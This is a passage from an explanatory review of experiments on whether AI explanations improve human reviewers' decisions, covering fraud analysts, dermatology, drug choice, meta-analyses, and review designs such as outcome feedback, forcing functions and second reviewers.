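Experiments need to pay participants by the same rule they use to score answers. Fourteen of the 39 studies paid everyone a flat amount, and 25 scored answers by a different rule from the one that determined pay. When an experiment asks for probabilities, the payment rule can reward people for misreporting what they think. Suppose someone believes that a borrower has a 70% chance of repaying, and loses money in proportion to the distance between their answer and the outcome. If they answer *p*, their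 expected loss is 0.7 × (1 − *p*) + 0.3 × *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1, so they should claim to be certain that the borrower will repay. If the loss is proportional to the square of the distance, the expected loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, so they should report what they believe. Statisticians call a rule that makes honest answers the best strategy a proper scoring rule.

A well-defined task also helps researchers find out why participants fall short. They may start with a wrong idea of how common the outcome is, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or judge the odds correctly but choose the wrong action. Hullman and colleagues suggest adding questions that separate these errors. An explanation that makes the display easier to read can't help someone who only has trouble choosing an action.

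Hullman and colleagues defend these requirements even for professionals who already know their field, arguing that an experiment which leaves participants to rely on their own knowledge also tests whether that knowledge matches the researchers' data. They would record participants' own predictions first and treat them as additional information. They acknowledge that a randomised experiment with a vague task can still show that one group did better than another, but not that either group decided badly.

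### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Two experiments at an online retailer show how much the realism of the task can matter. The retailer's model approves low-risk purchases automatically, rejects high-risk ones, and sends the rest to human analysts. Jesus and colleagues had three of these analysts review purchases in stages, first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and one of three kinds of feature attribution.

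The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The fall from 62.0% to 51.0% was significant at the 10% level the researchers used, which suggests that the score misled the analysts. The improvement from the score alone to explanations was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the first study had found a significant gain from explanations, but its results don't show one over the score alone.

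Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, whereas the real rate among reviewed purchases was 15%. The analysts could only accept or reject a purchase, though in their normal work they can also pass it to a senior colleague. Every mistake counted the same, regardless of the purchase's price.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of this and repeated the experiment with the same analysts, giving each analyst new purchases and using 500 purchases per condition. They measured the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss, because the customer might pay another way but might also never return. Letting through a $100 fraud counted as a $300 loss. They also added placebo explanations made of random or irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

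| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
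| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate and much faster. Explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving accuracy or revenue, and did no better than the placebos. Yet the analysts felt more confident with explanations, and were certain of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

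The table also shows why accuracy was the wrong measure. LIME has the highest accuracy and the greatest loss of revenue, although its revenue did not differ significantly from that of the score alone. Approving every purchase would have been about 85% accurate, better than any row in the table, but would have let every fraud through.

The second experiment is better evidence about this retailer, but it doesn't prove the explanations were useless, because it had only three analysts and about 75 frauds per condition. The analysts also all went through the stages in the same order, so practice or boredom may have affected the later results. In interviews, they said explanations helped them see where to look, and asked for a screen that would make the important data more prominent, which nobody had tested.

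### Enough wrong predictions

Over-reliance can show up only in cases where the model is wrong. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a rough estimate of how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. To detect a rise in over-reliance from 40% to 70%, as in the 100-case example, each group needs about 40 wrong predictions, or 200 cases if the model is right 80% of the time. A rise from 40% to 50% requires about 385 wrong predictions per group, or more than 1,900 cases. Detecting the accuracy difference between 72% and 76% also takes about 1,900 cases per group. Studies in which each reviewer decides many cases need even more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

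To save time, researchers may add extra wrong predictions, as Bergomi and colleagues did. This makes the model in the study less accurate than the one people will use, and participants who notice may stop following it. Hullman and colleagues often found studies that told participants the model's usual accuracy but then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. A safer approach is to keep the real error rate and recruit more reviewers. If that is impossible, researchers should tell participants how often the model is wrong on the cases they will see.

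Real users are harder to recruit than online volunteers, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. A study with novices can test whether people can read a chart, but not how an experienced fraud analyst combines an explanation with their own knowledge of fraud.

### Repeated exposure

As reviewers get used to a system, they may learn when the model errs, or stop checking it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with such changes. It defines four effects, which apply equally to explanations if everyone in the trial sees the predictions.

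Suppose that, three months into a trial, reviewers who have never seen explanations are right 72% of the time. Reviewers seeing them for the first time that day are right 76% of the time, those who have had them from the start 70%, and those who had them until the day before 69%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First day with explanations, against never | +4 points |
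| Habituation | Explanations all along, against first day | −6 points |
| Global | Explanations all along, against never | −2 points |
| Skilling | Explanations just withdrawn, against never | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-hour experiment would measure only the immediate gain of 4 points, so the organisation would introduce an explanation that makes decisions worse within three months. The skilling effect shows how reviewers would manage if the system failed.

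Many trials randomize, case by case, whether the reviewer gets an explanation. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give biased results when people adapt, because a reviewer who has seen explanations all week may judge the next case differently even without one. They propose assigning each reviewer to a schedule instead. Some reviewers always have explanations, some never do, and others start or stop having them at different dates. Comparing these groups gives all four effects, if the model stays the same and reviewers don't influence one another.

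Each schedule needs its own reviewers, which reduces precision. A bank with several hundred loan officers could fill the schedules, but three fraud analysts could not.

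## Whether explanations make reviewers more accurate

The three fraud analysts did no better with explanations than with the score alone, but we can't conclude much about reviewers in general from three people. Other researchers have pooled results from dozens of experiments, and several teams have run larger studies with doctors and medical students.

### Pooled results

To compare experiments on different tasks, Haag converts each result into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

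| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

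Where accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people who get a prediction and an explanation are about 5 points more accurate than people who get no help, but only about 1 point more accurate than people who get the prediction alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who got both would outscore a randomly chosen person who got only the prediction about 52.5% of the time. The two comparisons draw on different sets of experiments, so we can't divide the gain exactly between the prediction and the explanation, but most of it clearly comes from the prediction.

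Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies at low risk of bias and four at high risk. Common problems were that researchers didn't report how they had assigned people to groups, or that they excluded some participants afterwards. The four high-risk studies had an average effect of 0.28. Without them, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

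The figures don't show that one kind of explanation is better than another. Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but the intervals for similar examples and counterfactuals are wide and both include 0.11. Counterfactuals may still suit refused applicants better than reviewers, who have to work out whether the prediction is right.

Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the circumstances, but his own checks suggest it varies less. When he removed five unusual results, the average effect barely changed, at 0.10, and the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Most experiments are therefore consistent with a small gain of roughly the same size. The experiments measured only how accurately people chose between fixed options, and a hospital might also care about speed or what its staff learn.

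Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, compared people working with an AI system against whichever of the two did better alone. Across 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, the combination did worse on average, with an effect of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), although people with AI did better than people without it. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and providing explanations made no significant difference.

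Results from medical studies are as mixed as the rest. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found a gain, six found no effect and two found harm. This count weights small and large studies equally, and small studies can easily miss a small effect, so the results are compatible with Haag's average. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

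Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several of them, similar cases and concept-based explanations, which describe an image in terms people already use, were associated with both better decisions and better ratings. Feature attributions were associated mainly with better ratings. These findings are a reason to test similar cases and concepts further, but Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and Haag's pooled experiments do not show the same advantage for examples.

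### Skin conditions: lay people and physicians

The averages combine cases where the prediction was right with cases where it was wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, separated them in two large experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model was right about ten of the 12. Participants saw either the prediction with the model's confidence in it, or the same prediction with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or a paragraph written by a language model.

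The table shows how much each kind of help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no help.

| What they saw | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of explanation that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but written explanations of wrong predictions did significantly more harm than the prediction alone. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published paper written by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same figures for written explanations, a gain of about 13% when the model was right and a loss of about 21% when it was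 wrong.

In one example, the classifier called a harmless mole a melanoma, and the language model wrote that one half did not match the other, a standard warning sign. The mole was somewhat irregular, so a reader could see in the photograph what the text described, but someone without training wouldn't know that harmless moles can look like this too. When the prediction was right, lay people also gained more from written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor than from heat maps or similar images, so the quality of the reasoning evidently mattered little to them.

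The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph, with up to three guesses. The model was right about 79% of the time. Working alone, the physicians got their first guess right in 11.5% of cases. With the model's help, this rose by 21.5 points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone, at 25.8 points, and smallest with written explanations, at 17.7.

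Accounts of the published version emphasize this difference more than the 2025 preprint does. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians did best with only the prediction. In the preprint, the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and written explanations was not statistically significant and could easily have arisen by chance. It is safer to conclude that explanations did not detectably improve these physicians' accuracy.

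Both versions describe the physicians as resilient, because wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Part of that resilience may be an artefact of the task. At 11.5% accuracy, the physicians had few correct answers to lose, so their accuracy could not have fallen much even if they had adopted every wrong prediction.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", which the study defined as getting cases right only when the model was right. But someone who knows little dermatology would meet that definition on hard cases even if they ignored the model. The comparison is reasonable evidence that experience helps, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from resisting bad advice.

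Written explanations helped the physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without help). This could be useful in a clinic where unsure doctors ask for a second opinion. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence match accuracy less well when the prediction was wrong.

### Medical students choosing a drug

Students who can already answer many cases correctly have more accuracy to lose. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose the right drug for patients described in a paragraph, such as a 68-year-old man with high blood fats and a past heart attack. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 points among five drugs by how likely each was to be correct. They then saw a recommendation from the language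 model GPT-4o, with or without its reasoning, and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded them for reporting their true beliefs.

GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases, and the students had scored 61.7% on a preliminary test. Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy by the points a student gave to the correct drug. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points (from 87.4 to 93.7) when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 points (from 14.3 to 9.4) when the model was wrong, for an overall gain of 3.3 points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft of the same study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives changes of 4.3 and 4.6 points in its abstract, but its results table has the same 6.3 and 4.9 as the later paper.

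The draft also reports how many points students gave the correct drug before they saw the recommendation, so readers can compare the effect of the prediction with the effect of the explanation.

| Student's first choice | Model | Before any advice | After the prediction only | After prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
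| Wrong | Right | 8.4 | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The recommendation changed students' accuracy more than the explanation did, both when it was correct and when it was wrong. Among students who started out wrong, a correct recommendation raised accuracy by about 66 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 14. Among students who started out right, a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by about 44 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14. An organisation that left out explanations to prevent over-reliance would therefore still have most of it.

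Khanna and colleagues expected that showing the model's uncertainty would protect students. Some students saw two recommendations with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the model was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. The evidence that the two formats differ is weak, but there is no sign that the probabilities helped. The explanations, each a paragraph of confident reasoning, may have settled doubts that the probabilities had raised.

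A smaller trial found less benefit. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 111 inexperienced medical students to different kinds of explanation. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. When the explanations were misleading, the students' confidence also did not reliably indicate which of their answers were right.

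### Experiments in which explanations helped specialists

The most encouraging results come from specialists in the task. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed moles with a model's predictions, both with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant gain. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

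Comparing each dermatologist with themselves makes a small gain easier to detect, because differences in skill between people cancel out. But if the explanations came in the later phase, practice may have contributed to the gain. Haag left such experiments out of his meta-analysis for this reason, so the melanoma result is evidence additional to his average. The improvement is modest, but the experiment tested specialists and compared explanations with the prediction alone.

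An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, introduced a system that gives its reasons in dermatological terms. Its explanations agreed closely with dermatologists' own. With the explanations, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more, but those gains don't show that their diagnoses were more accurate.

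*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a larger gain. Physicians who read a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than physicians without a language model. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output, a diagnosis without the reasoning. This advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the physicians' experience, radiology expertise and familiarity with medical AI.

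The 7.2-point difference is the one that measures the explanation's effect, and it is far larger than Haag's average would suggest. More text doesn't seem to be the cause, since a third version, which listed several possible diagnoses, raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over no help, compared with 5.0 for the standard output. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps because a physician can compare each step with the image. We don't yet know whether the gain holds for other models and hospitals, and physicians may also have followed more wrong diagnoses despite the overall gain.

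Heat maps have also improved accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed the cause of respiratory failure from X-rays and case descriptions. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw predictions and heat maps from a reasonably accurate model, and by less when they saw only the predictions. But the explanations didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model.

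### Persuasive text

Language models can write a convincing case for almost any prediction, so Marusich and colleagues tested whether persuasiveness itself affects decisions. Their 320 online participants each judged 20 people using a table of facts. Some participants predicted whether an adult earned more than a certain income, and others whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

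Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would make people less accurate. People followed the model more often when they were given written explanations, whether its prediction was right or wrong. Unplanned analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

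These participants had no special knowledge of the people they judged, so they had little basis for rejecting an argument. Written explanations also led to over-reliance among the 85 doctors and medical students in *Fool Me Once?* (2024). Each assessed 80 chest X-rays, some without explanations and others with text, images or both.

The study also assessed the correctness of explanations and predictions separately. Explanations improved performance when a right prediction came with a correct explanation or a wrong prediction came with a faulty one. When the model was wrong but the explanation was correct, the explanation misled people into agreeing, so making explanations more accurate is not enough to make them safe. For example, the text might accurately describe a shadow on the lung while the model attributes it to the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the description against the X-ray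 will find it accurate and may take that as support for the diagnosis.

### More agreement, right or wrong

As in the earlier example of 100 cases, explanations can raise accuracy without helping anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones. If *p* is the share of predictions that are right, then

change in accuracy = *p* × gain when right − (1 − *p*) × loss when wrong

For lay people judging moles, the written explanation added 4.8 points to the effect of the prediction when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 points when the model was wrong. The table applies the formula to this group and to the medical students choosing drugs.

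| | Lay people and moles | Students and drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that were right | 83.3% | 73.4% |
| Explanation's effect when right | +4.8 | +6.3 |
| Explanation's effect when wrong | −6.5 | −4.9 |
| Overall effect | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| Model accuracy needed to break even | 58% | 44% |

Lay people's accuracy rose because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, any drop in accuracy on wrong predictions was an equal rise in agreement with them. The written explanation therefore increased agreement with wrong predictions more than with right ones, so people became slightly worse at telling them apart. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, gave Zewe a similar reason for lay people's improvement: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

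The break-even figures hold only if people would respond the same way to a worse model, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes. The figures are also based on counting every mistake equally. If each additional error from following a wrong prediction did about 3.7 times as much harm as each additional correct decision did good, the explanations would have no net benefit for the lay people; for the students, the ratio is about 3.5. A missed melanoma could well be that much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

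Both groups would have done better still by following every prediction. Lay people with the model's help were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model alone. The students with explanations gave about 71 points to the correct drug, and would have averaged about 73 by always giving all 100 to the model's choice. In these two experiments, explanations mostly moved people closer to the model's own performance. That is a gain in accuracy, but it undermines the usual reason for having a reviewer, which is to catch the model's mistakes.

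*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is an exception to this pattern. It tested people on visual pattern-completion puzzles, showing them the prediction and then the explanation, and recorded an answer after each. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. These results show no clear help or harm from the explanation, but the estimate is imprecise, and a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. People who have already answered after seeing the prediction may have little reason to change their answer when they see an explanation.

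### Expertise

The evidence doesn't clearly show that explanations help experts but not novices, so organisations can't simply decide by job title who should get them. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI assistance of any kind helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. Non-experts have more room to improve, so a larger gain for them doesn't mean that they use the model more wisely.

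Experts do seem to have an advantage when a prediction is wrong. Two of the reviewed studies found them less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the model's confidence was low, which is when a reviewer's own judgment matters most. But one study found that the experts who considered explanations useful performed worse with them, so an expert's approval of an explanation doesn't guarantee that it improves accuracy.

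Khanna and colleagues found that explanations were riskiest for capable students who were unsure of themselves. Explanations raised this group's accuracy by 3.6 points when the model was right and lowered it by 12.4 when the model was wrong. Students who scored poorly but were sure of their answers gained 9.9 points when the model was right and lost only about 2.5 when it was wrong.

This result is compatible with what Xu and colleagues found, though it looks like the opposite. People with more expertise have better grounds for rejecting a wrong prediction, but they also start with more correct answers to abandon. The capable students often had the right drug in mind and could abandon it for a wrong prediction. The primary care physicians rarely had the right diagnosis in mind, so when they followed a wrong prediction, they usually replaced one mistake with another.

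Whether an explanation helps depends on the reviewer's knowledge of the particular task. Written explanations of skin conditions did not measurably help primary care physicians, despite their medical expertise, whereas dermatologists improved with explanations of moles. An explanation that mentions an irregular border is useful to someone who knows how irregular a harmless mole can be. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify the prediction, although no experiment has yet given the same explanations of the same images to dermatologists, primary care physicians and lay people.

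### The task and the kind of explanation

How well an explanation suits the decision matters more than what kind it is. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task, because it then takes less mental work to apply. In a 2023 experiment by Herm that Haag cites, people classifying medical images did better and reported less effort with explanations of why the model had made its prediction than with more complicated kinds. In a 2023 study by Bauer and colleagues, similar explanations sometimes made people's investment decisions worse by changing how much weight they gave to different facts.

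Four of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed compared kinds of explanation. Explanations of the individual case worked better than descriptions of the model as a whole, raising performance in one study and agreement with the model in another. The two studies that compared different explanations of the individual case found no difference in performance. So a hospital has good reason to prefer explanations of individual cases, but little evidence for choosing between, say, two kinds of heat map.

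A dermatologist can check an explanation against the mole itself, but nothing in a loan file can confirm that the borrower will default. The accuracy gains in melanoma diagnosis and radiology are therefore weak evidence that explanations would help a loan officer, however experienced, predict default.

### Whether the model is better than the reviewer

Almost anything that makes people follow a model more often will raise their accuracy if the model is much more accurate than they are, and lower it if they are more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, for AI assistance in general, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate on their own, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is likely because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to rely on help.

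An organisation should therefore measure the accuracy of its reviewers and its model separately before it adds explanations. Suppose loan officers are right 70% of the time and the model 85%. Explanations that make the officers agree more with all predictions would probably improve accuracy, but so would letting the model decide most applications automatically. If the officers are right 85% of the time and the model 70%, explanations that persuade them whether or not the prediction is correct would make them less accurate. They would need explanations that help them spot the cases where the model is right and they are wrong.

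Averages also hide differences between cases. In the skin experiments, the model outperformed people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people outperformed the model when symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. A reviewer who knew which kind of case they were looking at could do better than either the model or a person alone. None of the explanations Xu and colleagues tested directly identified the kind of case. A heat map, similar images and a paragraph of reasoning all present the grounds for the prediction, and a model will still produce them when it has misread an unusual photograph.

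## Arranging a review so that wrong predictions are caught

An explanation rarely shows which kinds of case a model gets wrong. Reviewers could learn this from the outcomes of their past cases, but few experiments give them those outcomes.

### Telling reviewers how cases turned out

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only 10 of the studies gave any participants the right answer after each case. The table uses Vaccaro and colleagues' measure, on which a positive figure means that people and the model did better together than either did alone.

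| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. One plausible reason is that people need an explanation to see what the model relied on, and then the outcome to judge whether relying on it was wise. A loan officer who sees "high income" listed as the reason for a hundred approvals can't tell how far to trust that reason. If she later learns that many of the borrowers with seasonal jobs defaulted, she knows when to doubt it.

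However, the comparison is between studies, and none of the 74 varied feedback at random. The ten with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks, and the interval for the positive figure includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback, but this evidence does not establish that.

Feedback is also harder to give in lending than in an experiment. A loan may take years to go bad, and officers would hear about their mistaken approvals but not their mistaken refusals. A lender could let officers practise on finished loans and see the result at once, although these would include only loans that somebody had approved.

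### Making a prediction cheap to check

Reviewers who know that a model makes mistakes may still not look for them, because checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice. People can solve the case themselves, check the prediction or accept it, and they weigh the effort against the benefit. If a model is wrong one time in five, checking every case perfectly would earn an extra 0.2 cents per case when each right answer earns 1 cent, and an extra 10 cents when each earns 50 cents.

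In five experiments, 731 people in total had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

The path detectably reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took much more work, but not in small or medium ones. When the researchers wrote the same path out as directions ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong answers about as often as with the prediction alone. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent.

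Fok and Weld find the same pattern in 29 results from experiments on explained predictions. People working with the model beat both people alone and the model alone in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, showing the prediction with a confidence score worked too. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

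They add that an explanation can be easy to check and still not answer the question. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit proves only that it is reachable. They expect people would need to see the shortest paths to all three.

In Sun's experiment, people judged claims using an AI system's prediction and an explanation, and could open the source documents on the same screen. They judged the system's output well whichever explanation they saw. About two-thirds opened every document, perhaps because the explanations referred to the documents and they were easy to open. People followed the system's predictions less when they had used the documents, though people who read sources may be more careful to begin with.

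A lender could do something similar by showing the bank's record next to the reason "missed payments". An officer could then check in seconds whether the applicant missed payments, but not whether they will repay the loan.

### Making reviewers think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they accept a system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The suggestions were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

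| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the averages, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain. Forcing functions are therefore useful mainly where following a wrong prediction does more harm than overriding a right one.

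Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was larger among people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who got both the ingredient and the replacement right from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

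The three designs did about equally well, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. The order may matter less for professionals. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports an experiment with 149 loan specialists in which seeing the model's output before or after the application made no systematic difference.

### Letting a second reviewer settle disagreements

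People who have already given an answer tend to stick to it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. When a prediction conflicted with their own answer, people switched only 34% of the time if the prediction was correct and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

The paper proposes taking the decision to switch away from the first reviewer. A person and the model judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides, also without seeing the model's answer. If each person is right with probability *h*, the model with probability *m*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

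accuracy = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the model is right. With loan officers who are right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time, the accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%, slightly better than the model alone.

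To test the method on real answers, the researchers paired up people who had judged the same cases without help. The method was more accurate than giving people the model's advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. When the advice came with explanations, the method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, so the second person's judgment was little better than chance.

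The method is less suited to catching wrong predictions. When the model is wrong, both people have to be right, which in the loan example happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Across the ten datasets, the method's accuracy compared with advice was 10.4 points higher when the model was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. Its overall accuracy was higher because the model was right 77% of the time.

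It also needs more staff, because second opinions were necessary in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It makes sense to save the best reviewers for second opinions, because people of middling accuracy gained 9.7 points over AI advice when paired with a top performer but lost 3.3 when paired with a poor one. In a bank, two officers reading the same file may make the same mistake, which would reduce the benefit.

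### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems let people explore several hypotheses instead of giving them a single recommendation. A loan officer would see the evidence for and against "the applicant will repay", and then for and against "the applicant will default". Withholding a verdict is meant to keep the officer from deferring to the system.

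Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system on a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if she defaults) / P(evidence if she repays) ]

If 40% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers had missed a payment, a missed payment would multiply the odds of default by four, so its weight would be log 4, or about 1.4. Evidence with a negative weight counts against default. In experiments, people using this system were more accurate and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or people who got only an explanation. But they ignored the AI when it was right slightly more often than people who got a recommendation.

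Later tests are less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach did not improve decisions, and participants paid only superficial attention to the evidence on either side. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a text under one of five conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with alternatives to explore, or only evidence to explore. The designs biased people's answers differently, but people performed no better with one than with another.

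Removing the recommendation doesn't help reviewers who skim the evidence, and those who read it need more time for each case. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made at scale, which would include most consumer loans. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) still describes the approach as a long-term research agenda.

### Confidence, separate sources and coarser scores

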